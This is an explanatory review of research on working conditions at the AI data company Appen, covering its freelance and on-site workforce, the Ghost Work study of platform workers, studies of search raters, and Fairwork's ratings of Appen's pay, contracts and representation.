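# Research on working conditions at Appen: Ghost Work, the Fairwork ratings and studies of data annotators

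## Appen and the people who work for it

Appen is an Australian company that supplies human-made data to the builders of AI systems and search engines. It started in 1996 and trades on the Australian Securities Exchange. A client might order speech recordings in a rare language, labels on a million photographs, or scores for a chatbot's answers. Appen finds people to do the work, checks what they produce and delivers the data. Researchers use the term "data work" for human labour that produces, labels, checks or rates data used to build and test AI systems.

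Much data work happens at home, on a laptop. Fairwork, a research project at the Oxford Internet Institute that scores companies on labour standards, uses the term cloudwork for platform work that people can do from anywhere with an internet connection. Microwork is cloudwork split into tasks of seconds or minutes, usually with a small payment for each. Its best-known marketplace was Mechanical Turk. Amazon advertised it as a way to divide a long project into microtasks under a "pay-per-task model", and scheduled it to close on 30 September 2026. Other data work takes place in the offices of business process outsourcing (BPO) companies, which employ staff, often on site, to do work for other companies.

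Appen does business in all of these ways, which complicates the research on it because findings about its freelancers may not apply to its employees, and findings about Mechanical Turk workers may not apply to either group.

### What Appen sells, and how large it is

Appen's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) divides the company's services into collecting data, preparing it and evaluating finished models. Preparation includes labelling images, sound and text, and providing expert answers to train large language models. Evaluation includes red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into unsafe output. Appen's sales page, *AI Training Data & Human Data for AI Models*, lists newer, more technical services, including records of AI agents at work, labels for the laser scans that robots and vehicles use, and datasets of computer code.

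Appen's clients include Amazon, Salesforce and Nvidia, according to Fairwork (2025), which put the company's 2024 revenue at $234.3 million (all dollar figures are in US dollars). Revenue fell slightly to $230.8 million in 2025 but has grown since. Appen's *H1 FY26 results* (2026) report $119.9 million for the first half of 2026, 17% more than a year before. Quartr's *Appen (APX) investor relations material*, a machine-written summary of the company's filings, gives $73.9 million for the third quarter, up 34%. Appen expects $270 million to $300 million for the whole year, probably in the lower half of that range.

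Appen's five largest customers accounted for 67.9% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to its interim report (Appen, 2026).

Most writing about Appen repeats the company's own figure for the size of its crowd, "more than 1 million skilled contractors" in over 200 countries and territories. According to its accounts, Appen spent $54.3 million on "crowd service costs" in the first half of 2026. Even if all of that had gone to workers, a million people would have earned an average of about $54 each over the six months, and at most half of them could have earned more than $109. The million is therefore closer to a list of people Appen could call on than to a workforce. Surveys of "Appen's workers" reach some of the active minority, whose size can't be worked out from the company's figure.

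Some older research is relevant to Appen because it covers two companies that Appen later bought. At the end of 2017 Appen bought Leapforge, an American supplier of search raters (people who follow written guidelines to judge how well search results answer a query), for about $80 million. In 2019 it bought Figure Eight for $175 million, plus up to $125 million more depending on later results. Figure Eight was called CrowdFlower until 2018. Academics both used and studied its microtask platform, and Appen's present annotation software grew out of it. Studies of either company from before Appen bought it are evidence about the origins of Appen's crowd, but only weak evidence about the pay and rules that Appen later set.

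### Three ways of working for Appen

Search rating is remote work, but it can resemble a part-time job, since the same rater may work on one client's project for months or years. Maddie Chang, writing on the labour-law blog OnLabor in early 2024, summarised interviews by the Tech Equity Collective, an advocacy group, with contract workers across the technology industry. According to her summary, the technology company manages the tasks, while the contractor manages pay, benefits and protections. Appen therefore formally sets a rater's pay, but the client's budget and rules limit it. Google had a $15 minimum wage for its suppliers' staff, but its raters earned less because a cap on their hours kept them from qualifying. Many American raters held part-time jobs at RaterLabs, a subsidiary that Appen had acquired along with Leapforge, while raters elsewhere were usually freelancers. Both groups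 depended on the client for their supply of work.

The Dutch research organisation SOMO makes a broader charge about the industry in the title of its *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026). Appen's split with Google over raters' pay is one example of how a client can shape terms without being the employer.

The looser kind of work consists of remote microtasks and short projects. People sign up on CrowdGen, Appen's website for its crowd, where they look for projects, apply, take qualifying tests and manage their payments. They are independent contractors, so in most countries minimum-wage law does not protect them and they depend on company policy instead. Appen sets the rates. In an April 2025 statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Appen said that contributors earn above the minimum wage for their region and that it takes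 local living costs into account "to the best of our ability". In its *Crowd Code of Ethics*, the company promises only to "strive to provide above minimum wage compensation". Neither document shows what workers earn once their unpaid time is counted.

These workers have no guarantee of another project. Fairwork notes on its page of cloudwork scores that Appen reported a new job board and a way to limit applications when a project is nearly full, which should spare some people a pointless application. These changes cannot make demand steadier. Appen told investors that it kept a wide revenue forecast because projects can start at short notice and grow quickly. For freelancers, this means plenty of work in some weeks and none in others.

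The third arrangement is on-site employment. Appen has listed such workplaces in Vietnam, China, Malaysia, India and the Philippines. Researchers know most about a BPO centre at Imus, in the Philippine province of Cavite, where about 1,400 data workers had jobs in September 2024. Appen employs them and, Fairwork found, pays a fixed ₱16,222.73 (around $278) a month before deductions. Managers assign the work, so employees don't have to look for it. They still depend on clients' orders, because Appen sends people home unpaid when a project ends or shrinks, which it calls mandatory time off.

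Appen seems to be relying more on employees relative to freelancers, at least as measured by spending. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its spending on the crowd rose by 6%, while its spending on "project employees" rose by 66%, from $13.1 million to $21.6 million. Project employees now account for 29% of the combined spending, up from 20% a year earlier. The accounts don't specify which countries these employees work in or whether all of them work on site, so it is unclear whether more people now work under conditions like those at Cavite. But research that covers only the remote crowd now gives a less complete picture of the company than it used to.

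### A rating task and a labelling task, from order to payment

Appen uses three pieces of software for most of its work outside China. Staff design projects and manage the crowd in Mercury, and workers use CrowdGen. The labelling or rating can be done in the AI Data Platform (ADAP), which clients can also operate themselves, though some prefer their own tools. The two examples below are invented but follow the usual course of such jobs.

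Suppose a search company has changed the program that ranks its results and wants to know whether the change helps users. It runs several thousand real queries through the old and new versions. Then it orders ratings of the results from Appen, specifying the languages and supplying guidelines that can run to well over a hundred pages. Appen sets up the project and advertises it. A worker applies, studies the guidelines and takes a test. If she passes, she starts receiving tasks. One task shows her the query "bicycle repair", the searcher's town and a web page. She works out what the searcher probably wanted, opens the page, sees that it is for a shop in another country, and gives it a low score.

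Other raters score the same page, so one careless judgement has little effect. The search company averages the scores for each version of the ranking and compares them. If the new ranking does better over thousands of queries, its engineers have a reason to adopt it. The ratings measure how well a ranking works, and Google has long said that no single rating moves a page up or down its results. Appen adds up the worker's approved tasks or hours and pays her, usually some weeks later.

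A rater's unpaid time falls mostly outside the tasks. She may earn nothing while she searches for a project, applies, reads the guidelines and sits the test, and if she fails, she may never be paid for those hours. Later, she has gaps between tasks when the queue is empty. If the project allows a fixed number of minutes for each task, a difficult page can take longer than she may bill for. A rater who earns $12 for each paid hour, and who spends one unpaid hour for every three paid ones, makes $36 in four hours, or $9 an hour. A platform can therefore advertise a rate above the minimum wage while the worker earns less than the minimum wage for her total time.

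Surveys are needed to measure how much of the work at Appen is unpaid. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America and TechEquity on data workers in the United States, treats waiting for work and unpaid training as part of workers' difficulty in making ends meet. It covers American data workers as a whole, so it cannot provide a figure for Appen.

In the image task, a retailer wants software that recognises goods in customers' photographs, and orders labels for 100,000 pictures of bags and shoes. The retailer or Appen loads the pictures into the annotation platform and writes instructions for workers to draw a box around each item, then choose its type from a list. The platform sends out the pictures in small batches. It usually includes some pictures whose correct labels are already known, as a hidden test of each worker's accuracy. It may also send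 the same picture to several people and keep the label that most of them choose.

Unlike the search ratings, these labels go into the product itself. During training, the software predicts what each picture contains, and an algorithm adjusts it slightly whenever the prediction differs from the human label. The engineers hold back some labelled pictures to measure how often the finished software is wrong. A systematic mistake by the labellers, such as calling every boot a shoe, can therefore make the product less accurate without being detected, because the test labels contain the same mistake.

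A freelancer on this job typically earns a few cents for each accepted picture. Time spent searching for work and taking the qualifying test is again unpaid, as is time spent puzzling over an unclear instruction or redoing a batch that a checker has rejected. At Cavite, where employees label the same kind of photographs, taking longer over a picture does not reduce the monthly wage. But employees are under pressure to meet a daily target, and they lose whole days of pay when there are no orders.

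### The loss of Google, and Appen's work since

In March 2024 Appen lost its contract to supply Google with search raters. Chang gives its value as $83 million. That probably represents about one year's business, since Appen's revenue from Google was $21.9 million in the third quarter of 2023, according to Finance News Network's *Appen finds footing in AI market despite loss of Google*.

The loss of the Google contract led to layoffs among the raters, a year after some of them had protested at Google's headquarters for better wages and benefits. Chang wrote that it was unclear what or who would replace them, and gave no number for those affected. Appen's direct costs, mostly payments to the crowd and to project employees, come to about 63% of its revenue in 2026. If the share was similar for Google's work, roughly $50 million a year in workers' income depended on this one contract. Raters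 had no say in its renewal, and their performance may have had nothing to do with the decision. Rules about fair dismissal on a platform would not remove this kind of insecurity.

Appen recovered from losing Google sooner than its raters could count on recovering. It cut its own staff, and Capital Brief's *Appen revenue jumps on AI growth* reported revenue of $66.7 million for the last quarter of 2024, compared with $71.9 million a year earlier, when Google was still a client. The business that replaced Google's was of a different kind and largely in a different region. Projects for generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, rose from 22% of revenue in 2024 to 33% in 2025. Appen China, a division that also covers Japan and Korea, had revenue of $76.2 million in the first half of 2026, up 80% from a year earlier and nearly two thirds of the total. Revenue at Appen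 Global, which covers everywhere else, fell 27% to $43.7 million. Appen attributed the fall to lower volumes of "traditional work" that new projects had not yet offset.

The accounts assign revenue to the country of the legal entity that holds the contract, so they do not show that two thirds of the workers are now in China. Part of the Chinese division's growth also comes from helping Chinese technology companies expand abroad, which requires speakers of other languages. But the division runs its own platforms, including one for recruiting experts that uses AI to conduct job interviews, and studies of people who work through CrowdGen or in Cavite provide little evidence about conditions on those platforms.

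Appen's own surveys suggest that the recovery did not please its crowd workers. The company asks customers and crowd workers how likely they are to recommend it, then subtracts the percentage of detractors from the percentage of enthusiasts. Appen's annual report shows that the customers' score rose from 57 to 68 between 2024 and 2025, while the crowd workers' score fell from 33 to 22. The score does not show why it fell, and it excludes anyone who had already stopped answering Appen's surveys, as many former Google raters presumably had.

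## Fieldwork and interviews: Ghost Work and the study of search raters

Researchers have to talk to data workers to find out what they think of the work, because a satisfaction score can fall without showing why. The best-known attempt is *Ghost Work* (2019), by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, both at Microsoft Research. The book describes work much like Appen's, and its title has become a common name for such work, but Appen was not one of the companies Gray and Suri studied.

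### Five years of research on four platforms

Gray and Suri started in 2013 and spent five years on the project. They and their team conducted more than 200 interviews in the United States and India, often in workers' homes, and collected tens of thousands of survey responses. They also ran dozens of online experiments, traced which workers were in contact with one another, and studied the people who built the platforms or hired through them. They learned about individual lives from the interviews and used the surveys to judge whether what they heard was common.

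Gray and Suri chose four platforms: Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Microsoft's Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS), LeadGenius and Amara. UHRS is Microsoft's internal platform for giving outside workers small tasks, such as tagging an image or judging whether a search result fits a query. LeadGenius paid people to research sales prospects, and Amara, a non-profit, paid them to caption and translate videos. UHRS is the closest of the four to Appen's business because its tasks include search rating. Gray and Suri treat it as a stand-in for the internal platforms of other large technology companies.

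The book's figures on workers' motives come from a survey that Chen, Suri and Gray (2019) describe in *More Than Money*. Of the 2,762 people who agreed to take part, 1,729 gave complete answers and passed an attention check. Of these, 1,144 used Microsoft's UHRS, 451 used MTurk, 174 used LeadGenius and 167 used Amara, and some used more than one. UHRS users made up about two thirds of the sample, so averages across all respondents mostly reflect their answers.

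On MTurk the researchers offered the survey openly and also placed it inside an email-sorting task to reach people who normally avoid surveys. They couldn't do this on UHRS, where outside vendors control workers' access. The MTurk answers date from the winter of 2013–14 and the UHRS answers from September 2014 to July 2015, so some of the differences between the two groups may be due to timing. The survey also missed anyone who had already stopped using a platform.

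### Kala, Ayesha and the links to Appen

Neither the introduction to *Ghost Work* nor its chapter on motives mentions Appen, Leapforge or Lionbridge, another supplier of search raters. The *Bibliography* posted by the book's Japanese publisher, Shobunsha, has no entry for any of the three, but it includes a 2017 article by the journalist Annalee Newitz about Google's raters, some of whom worked for Leapforge a few months before Appen bought it. The longer working bibliography on the book's website, *Ghost Work* (2020), lists two pages from Appen's site, which the authors consulted on 5 February 2018. They had evidently looked at what Appen sold, but its sales pages are not evidence of how it treated its workers.

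Two people in the introduction to Ghost Work have indirect links to Appen. One is Kala, a 43-year-old mother in Bangalore with a degree in electrical engineering, who works on UHRS from a corner of her bedroom. In one scene she asks her teenage sons whether an English phrase is obscene, and clicks "no" when they decide it isn't. She gets her tasks through an outsourcing company that supplies workers to Microsoft, as Appen supplies workers to its own clients. Gray and Suri do not name the company. Kala checks for tasks almost every day but rarely finds more than 15 hours of them in a week. Her case shows how irregular such work can be, but it isn't evidence of how often Appen's workers have the same trouble.

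Ghost Work's other link to Appen is Ayesha, who works from her kitchen in Hyderabad, comparing two photographs of an Uber driver. Uber's software flagged his new selfie after he shaved off his beard. Ayesha must decide whether the photographs show the same man before a timer runs out, or she earns nothing. She gets the job through CrowdFlower, whose successor Appen bought in 2019. Gray and Suri had spent time with workers like her, but they did not watch her do this task. They write, "We never saw the ghost work that Ayesha could do for CrowdFlower."

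The scene is thus a reconstruction of how such a check might go, but it has been repeated as if it were an observation. In *Ghost Work Reader's Guide*, Gray and Suri list Ayesha's "constant stress" over the timer among the design problems they uncovered, and Jacobin's review, *The Ghost Workers in the Machine* (2021), opens with the same kind of Uber ride. Even a direct observation would have described CrowdFlower before Appen owned it.

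### What makes it ghost work

Gray and Suri's guide defines ghost work as "labor conditions that fail to see or intentionally devalue" people's contributions. Under this definition, the same task may or may not be ghost work, depending on the conditions. Captioning a video might be ghost work if the company advertises the captions as automatic, but not if the client knows the captioner's name and pays her properly. Gray defended this reading in Georgian's podcast episode *Ghost Work*, where she called the term a provocation and said it did not describe one particular kind of work. In MIT Technology Review's *The AI gig economy is coming for you*, she said a job becomes ghost work when the selling point is that no humans are involved.

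*Ghost Work* uses the term less consistently, referring to people "doing ghost work" and to "ghost work platforms" as though it named an occupation. The book also puts the number of Americans involved at about 20 million, citing a 2016 survey by the Pew Research Center. But Pew counted people who had earned money from online or offline tasks, and most of the offline tasks, such as driving passengers, have nothing to do with the hidden labour behind AI. The figure is therefore far too broad to use as a count of data workers.

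Gray and Suri's central argument concerns the "paradox of automation's last mile". By the "last mile" they mean whatever people can manage but software, for the time being, cannot. Engineers automate a task, and the software handles most cases but fails on the rest. The company pays people to deal with the failures and uses their answers as training data. After training the software on these answers, the company tries to automate something harder and needs people again. Gray and Suri give content moderation as one example. Social media created a vast number of posts to check, filters removed some of them, and workers judged those the filters could not.

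This is a plausible account of why demand for human judgement has continued despite many predictions that it would end. Appen's move from photo labels to expert answers for chatbots fits it well. But it does not show that the new tasks will be as plentiful as the old ones, or that the same people will get them. Outside its Chinese division, Appen's new projects have not yet made up for the traditional work it lost, and a person who labelled shoes may not qualify to write chemistry problems.

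The paradox also doesn't support the book's most striking forecast, that 60% of global employment could become on-demand gig work by 2055. *Ghost Work in Modi's India* (2019), a review from the American foreign-policy institute FPRI, repeated that number as the authors' estimate. Very little of the forecast rests on the fieldwork. According to the reader's guide, it comes from extending the growth of online gig work and combining it with trends in contract staffing and temporary agencies.

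Gray and Suri use the term "algorithmic cruelty" for what happens when software manages people and nobody is there to listen to them. A company's program sends out tasks, checks the results and releases payment through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that lets one program use another. If the program rejects a worker's answer or closes her account, she may have no one to ask why. They interviewed workers in both countries who had lost their accounts and final payments without an explanation or a chance to appeal.

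Much of the harm is less dramatic. Justin, an American father of two, had to label pictures of "camelback" couches and spent unpaid time finding out what the word meant. Others kept refreshing a page to avoid missing tasks. Gray and Suri argue that platforms pass on to workers the costs of recruitment, training and idle time, which a conventional employer would pay. Their interviews are strong evidence that this happens, but they do not measure how much it costs a typical worker.

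### Who did the work, and why

According to the guide, nearly 80% of UHRS workers were between 18 and 37, more than 70% were men and more than 85% had at least a bachelor's degree. The guide takes these numbers from the book's first chapter without naming a survey, but they likely come from the 2014–15 survey of UHRS. They describe respondents on one platform a decade ago and are not a reliable profile of Appen's crowd.

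The 1,729 survey respondents gave their main reason for doing this work. Depending on the platform, between 46% and 71% chose money. The rest chose self-improvement, such as learning a skill, or self-determination, which meant using spare time or being their own boss. Compared with respondents who put money first, those who put self-determination first had about two and a half times the odds of working on UHRS and less than half the odds of working on MTurk.

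At least 46% of workers on every platform put money first, so Chen and colleagues went too far in concluding that UHRS workers are "not primarily motivated by money". UHRS workers were less likely than others to put money first, but the comparison did not adjust for country, and workers outside the United States were less likely to name money as their main reason. Chen and colleagues suggest that some Indian workers may feel uncomfortable giving that answer, or that Indians who can afford a computer and an internet connection already have some financial security. Neither explanation would make low pay acceptable. TechEquity and CWA, the communications workers' union, later surveyed 160 American data workers and found that 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities.

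Gray and Suri report that 30% of workers had not received pay for work they had done. This figure, the book's most quoted on unpaid work, comes from a national survey they ran with Pew in 2016, not from the survey of the four platforms. The guide attributes it in one place to "those doing ghost work" and in another, more precisely, to "gig workers" who had gone unpaid at least once. It does not mean that 30% of tasks went unpaid, and it does not cover Indian workers, since the survey was American.

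*Ghost Work* states that experienced workers can earn about as much per hour as they would in an entry-level service job, but this is hard to reconcile with its fieldwork. Joan, who lives in Houston with her elderly mother and has years of practice on MTurk, makes about $40 in a ten-hour day, or $4 an hour. The federal minimum wage is $7.25, and the guide also states that only 4% of MTurk workers earn more than that, so Joan's pay seems much more typical than the pay *Ghost Work* describes.

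Many workers nonetheless had good reasons to stay. Kumuda, a mother of two in Chennai, earned nearly 25,000 rupees a month (about $350), mostly from MTurk, and became the highest earner in her town. Her in-laws had doubted that she could make real money alone with a laptop, but later supported her. Asra, in Hyderabad, could contribute to her household without taking a job outside it. Lakshya, an engineer paralysed from the waist down in an accident, turned to online work after a year of rejections. He worked almost 200 hours in one month on UHRS, sorting news, reviewing adult content and judging search terms for Microsoft's Bing. The platform hid his disability from the people giving out the tasks, but it also hid everything else about him, which made it easier for them to forget he was there.

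Gray and Suri think people put up with the work's drawbacks largely because the other jobs open to them are poor, and they do not take such stories as proof that the work is good. For example, women could fit tasks around childcare, but this left the childcare with them. The survey showed the same pattern on a larger scale, with women working about as many hours as men but more often during the day and on weekdays.

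Most people who joined a platform tried a few tasks and left, a smaller group worked now and then, and a minority did most of the work. Gray and Suri point out that even an unused account has some value to a platform, because it makes the available workforce look larger to customers. This helps explain why Appen might advertise a crowd of a million, though they were not writing about Appen.

### Objections to the book

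The choice of countries limits the conclusions the book can support. Gray and Suri picked the United States and India because these had the largest pools of on-demand workers. On MTurk, that was partly an effect of Amazon's payment system. Chen and colleagues note that Amazon paid workers in those two countries in money, while workers elsewhere could receive gift cards. The map insert to *Ghost Work* (2019) also leans towards MTurk, since it plots where MTurk workers said they lived in the spring of 2014.

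Gray and Suri argue that their conclusions hold across the on-demand economy because they compared four very different platforms. The comparison makes it unlikely that the problems were peculiar to Amazon, but it doesn't show that the findings apply to salaried employees in an office such as Appen's in Cavite.

Matt Bodie, a labour-law scholar who reviewed Ghost Work for Jotwell in 2019, admired its fieldwork but was disappointed by its legal analysis. Gray and Suri propose a new legal definition of employment that does not depend on full-time work, which Bodie found vague. He also found their history muddled, because they seemed to link a court case and a statute about collective bargaining to the definition of employment in the federal minimum-wage law. That law covers anyone an employer will "suffer or permit to work", and Bodie thought this broad phrase would have been a better starting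 point. His criticism is relevant to Appen's freelancers, most of whom fall outside minimum-wage law.

Ghost Work's other, more concrete remedies are ratings and work histories that workers can take from one platform to another, a shared code of good practice, union-like bodies to settle pay disputes, and a safety net that does not depend on having an employer. The book cites LeadGenius and Amara as evidence that better conditions are possible. LeadGenius set a minimum wage and regular hours, and raised hourly pay by 8% for people who reliably turned up for their shifts. But Amara paid only about 350 people a month, and neither company shows that a business with far more workers, and a few clients who can leave at short notice, would choose to do the same.

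Gray and Suri worked for Microsoft, which owns UHRS, the platform that supplied most of the motives survey's respondents. Working there probably helped them reach people whom outsiders could not have surveyed, but some workers may have been careful about what they told researchers from the company that provided their tasks. The team tried to reduce this risk by keeping individual answers from the platform's operators.

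The guide's list of facts also gives an hourly earnings figure for Amazon's platform but none for Microsoft's. This need not reflect favouritism, since outside researchers had been able to log what people earned on MTurk, while UHRS was closed to them. The authors also include material unfavourable to Microsoft. They recount that it paid $97 million in 2000 to settle a lawsuit on behalf of about 8,000 long-term temporary workers, and their working bibliography lists a petition asking the company to treat UHRS workers fairly. Microsoft promotes the book as a "necessary and revelatory expose" on its research page *Social Media Services*, and Fordham Law News' *Ghosts in the Machine* (2020) reports that the book won the university's McGannon Center book prize. None of this establishes whether UHRS workers held anything back. An independent survey of the platform would be a better test.

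### Interviews with search raters

Research on Google's raters is smaller in scale but closer to the work that was one of Appen's main lines of business until 2024. Paško Bilić, a researcher in Zagreb, published "Search algorithms, hidden labour and information control" in the journal *Big Data & Society* in 2016 and summarised it in *The hidden human labour behind search engine algorithms* in 2017. He used documents, including Google's rating guidelines, rather than interviews with raters.

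Bilić examined Google's claim to neutrality. The company had built its reputation on keeping ordinary search results separate from advertising and free from tampering. In his post for the LSE, Bilić argued that the raters complicate this claim, because trade secrecy prevents outsiders from tracing the effects of a rater's judgement. According to a passage in the Platform Cooperativism Resource Library, Google needed raters in many places because people in different cultures interpret results differently, and no formula had captured those differences. Bilić's documents show why a search company would want human discretion, but not how much discretion raters had.

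Colten Meisner, Brooke Erin Duffy and Malte Ziewitz held 21 in-depth interviews with raters around the world and analysed the documents used to train them for *The labor of search engine evaluation* (2022), published in *New Media & Society*. Google had said it wanted to make its systems more sensitive to human subtlety, but the raters felt that their own work had become algorithmic. They described it in terms of standardisation, discipline and invisibility, and the researchers warned that such conditions could dehumanise workers.

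The two studies point to a conflict in the job. A search company hires people for their judgement, but it can only compare thousands of ratings if everyone judges in roughly the same way. Long guidelines and accuracy checks help to achieve this. Suppose a rater knows that a phrase has a local meaning that the guidelines miss. If her contractor measures accuracy by how often she agrees with other raters, she has a reason to give the answer she expects from them, even when she thinks it is wrong. The pressure would be greater if a low score could lose her the project.

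The 21 interviews by Meisner and colleagues show that some raters experienced the work this way, but they can't show what share did. Some of those interviewed may have worked for Google through Appen, which was still supplying raters when the study appeared. The study's abstract does not separate the raters by contractor, so its findings concern Google's rating system as a whole. The findings do not contradict the UHRS survey, in which many workers said they valued being their own boss. That survey was about why people did the work, and someone can choose a job for its hours while disliking how closely it controls her judgement.

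Since clients usually write the guidelines, some researchers have studied the clients instead. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) examines how people who commission data work picture the workers and their motives and methods, to find ways to improve the job. Early in her research, Gray had asked people who hired on the platforms what they knew about those doing their tasks. Some said they didn't know, and others replied, "Why would I want to know that!?"

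## Scoring against published standards: Fairwork's cloudwork ratings, 2021 to 2025

A client who wants to know how a platform treats its workers can look up its Fairwork score. Fairwork gave Appen's remote platform 4 points out of 10 in 2021 and 3 in 2022, 2023 and 2025. Unlike Gray and Suri's book, these ratings are about Appen itself, but they are better evidence of what Appen has put in writing than of how its workers fare.

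### How Fairwork awards a point

Fairwork judges platforms on five principles: fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each principle has two criteria, called thresholds, worth one point each. A platform can earn the second point only if it has earned the first. For example, a platform that pays everyone the minimum wage gets no credit unless it can also show that it pays on time for all completed work.

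To score platforms for the latest round, Fairwork (2025) read contracts and public policies, sent managers a questionnaire about each part of each threshold, and surveyed workers. The core team agreed on the scores, and then five colleagues reviewed them, three from Oxford and two from Fairwork's teams in other countries. When managers refuse to take part, the team has only the documents and the survey.

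Fairwork withholds a point when it does not find enough evidence, so a missing point does not prove that the platform fails to meet the standard. A low score can result from bad conditions, poor documentation or managers who did not reply.

Fairwork's surveys cover many countries but few workers on each platform. The first and largest, reported in *Work in the Planetary Labour Market* (2021), questioned 792 workers in 75 countries about 17 platforms. The 2025 round had 776 respondents in 100 countries, with at most 70 from any one platform. Fairwork spreads its respondents fairly evenly across continents, requires at least a month's experience on the platform, and recruits most of them through the platforms. It uses their answers to check whether policies work as managers describe, and it does not treat the samples as representative. If several Appen workers report late payment, there is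 good reason to doubt a manager's assurance that workers are paid on time, but their reports don't show how common late payment is.

### Appen's points, threshold by threshold

| Threshold | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Workers are paid on time and for all completed work | 1 | – | – | – |
| 1.2 Workers earn at least the local minimum wage | 1 | – | – | – |
| Precarity and overwork are mitigated (2.2 in 2021, 2.1 since) | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
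| Health and safety risks are mitigated (2.1 in 2021, 2.2 since) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.1 Terms and conditions are clear and available | – | – | – | – |
| 3.2 Contracts match the way people actually work | – | – | – | – |
| 4.1 Decisions affecting workers follow due process | – | 1 | – | – |
| 4.2 Management is equitable | – | – | – | – |
| 5.1 Workers have representation and freedom of association | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
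| 5.2 Workers have collective governance or bargaining | – | – | – | – |
| **Total** | **4** | **3** | **3** | **3** |

Fairwork changed its criteria between the first two rounds, so the fall from 4 to 3 does not show that conditions at Appen got worse. Fairwork (2022) said that the new version "raised the bar in certain thresholds" and that this partly explained why some scores fell. The two thresholds for fair conditions also swapped numbers. Threshold 2.1 covered safety in 2021 and has covered the supply of work since then. Comparing the reports by number alone therefore makes it look as if Appen kept a point that it had only just gained.

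One test also became easier. In 2021 a platform earned the point for reducing precarity only if it managed both the number of workers and the way it shared out jobs. From 2022 either was enough. Appen first earned the point in 2022, so the new rule may have helped as much as anything Appen did.

Fairwork's *Appen (Cloudwork)*, the web page that gives reasons for Appen's points, labels the two pay thresholds for the latest round "minimum wage" and "living wage" (pay that covers a basic but decent standard of living). In the 2025 report, however, the first threshold was full and timely payment, and the second was the minimum wage. A reader of the web page could easily, and wrongly, take the first blank to mean that Appen had failed to show it pays the minimum wage.

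### The two points for pay

In 2021 only Appen and Workana, a freelancing platform based in Buenos Aires, earned the minimum-wage point. Appen's evidence was a statement in its Crowd Code of Ethics that its "goal is to pay our crowd above minimum wage in every market", together with a formula for setting pay according to the local minimum. Neither the statement nor the formula showed what workers had earned.

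Fairwork accepts either a policy or earnings data as evidence. For piece rates, Fairwork (2023) explains, at least 85% of workers must earn more than a fair rate, which the researchers calculate from three numbers:

fair rate per task = minimum hourly wage ÷ (average tasks per hour ÷ 1.2)

The 1.2 is an allowance for less experienced workers, who are slower. Suppose the minimum wage is $6 an hour and workers complete an average of 60 tasks an hour. A rate of 10 cents a task would earn the average worker the minimum wage, but the allowance raises the fair rate to 12 cents, so that someone who completes only 50 tasks an hour also earns $6. The platform has to pass this test for every type of task.

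The formula does not separately account for time spent looking for tasks or taking unpaid tests, which Fairwork covers under its precarity threshold. Since 2022, the pay threshold has also required that workers reach the minimum after costs such as platform fees, and that the platform tell them roughly how long a task will take before they accept it.

Fairwork wrote in 2022 that Appen had "made progress" towards a system for guaranteeing the minimum wage, and in 2023 and 2025 it acknowledged that the company had a minimum-wage policy. Appen received no point for this evidence in any of these rounds because it had not met threshold 1.1. The blanks in the table therefore do not show that Appen pays less than the minimum wage, and the point it received in 2021 did not prove that it paid more.

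To meet threshold 1.1, a platform must satisfy all of several conditions. Clients must be unable to avoid paying for completed work, payment must arrive within an agreed time, and workers must be able to withdraw their money regularly in a national currency. If a client rejects work, the worker should get a reason, a chance to redo it and, if she still objects, a decision from a neutral third party. The client may not use work it has rejected. Fairwork does not say which of these conditions Appen missed.

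One possible explanation comes from a worker in Peru whom Fairwork calls Alejandra. She had found Appen on LinkedIn after the pandemic ended her job on a cultural project, and for a long time it paid her promptly. In August 2024 Appen moved its workers to CrowdGen. Her next payment came about two weeks late, she could no longer see reports of her earnings, and her requests for help got automated replies. Members of a closed Facebook group told her they had not been paid either. This happened while Fairwork was collecting data for the 2025 round, so it may have counted against Appen, though Fairwork doesn't make the connection.

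### What microworkers earned in 2023

Fairwork published its clearest figures on microworkers' pay in 2023. They come from 250 survey respondents in 51 countries who worked on five platforms: Appen, Clickworker, Microworkers, Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Remotasks, which belongs to the data company Scale AI. On average, respondents spent 23.5 hours a week on the platforms and earned $50.30, which Fairwork puts at $2.15 an hour.

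Only 17.2 of those hours were paid. Dividing the same $50.30 by the paid hours gives about $2.92 an hour, so unpaid time cut hourly earnings by roughly a quarter. Looking for jobs or clients was the main unpaid activity, at 38.4%, followed by qualifying tests at 28% and applications at 12.4%. These percentages correspond to 96, 70 and 31 of the 250 respondents, which suggests they are the shares of respondents who named each activity as their main one, rather than shares of unpaid time.

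A year earlier, Fairwork had found an average of 8.5 unpaid hours a week among workers on all kinds of platforms, including freelance designers and translators. Only about 10% of that sample named qualifying tests as their main unpaid activity. Tests seem to burden microworkers in particular, while designers and translators are more likely to lose time on pitches and clients who want extra work.

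None of these figures is an average for Appen. Fairwork surveyed at most 60 people per global platform in 2023, so Appen's workers made up less than a quarter of the 250, and the report does not give their earnings separately. The averages also depend on the mix of countries, which Fairwork chose to cover the continents, not to match where microworkers live. An hourly wage of $2.15 is far below the legal minimum in some of the 51 countries and may be above it in others. In its first report, Fairwork called working out average pay a "prohibitive task" because nobody knew how many workers there were.

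Alejandra's account concerns Appen but covers only one worker. She worked six to nine hours a day, including unpaid training and tests, and hoped to make $10 to $15, which would have been $1.11 to $2.50 an hour. On some days she made only $1 or $3. She got alerts when tasks were available, but other workers had often taken them by the time she reached her computer.

The essay on AI work in the same 2023 report makes two mistakes about Appen. It states that no microwork platform earned a point for representation, but the report's scores give Appen that point. It also states that the researchers found no evidence of minimum-wage policies at these companies, but the text accompanying the scores says that Appen supplied evidence of such a policy. The scores and their explanations are the better source.

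### Points for written policies

Two of Appen's three points in 2023 rested largely on one document, its Global Ethical Sourcing and Modern Slavery Policy. Fairwork cited it for the safety point because it covers trafficking, forced labour and workplace safety, and for the representation point because it lists freedom of association among its principles. Fairwork says that Appen met every condition for the safety point, including warning workers about disturbing content before they accept a job and penalising clients who endanger them. Fairwork's published reasons do not explain how Appen handles these dangers, which are much more likely than trafficking for someone labelling photographs at home.

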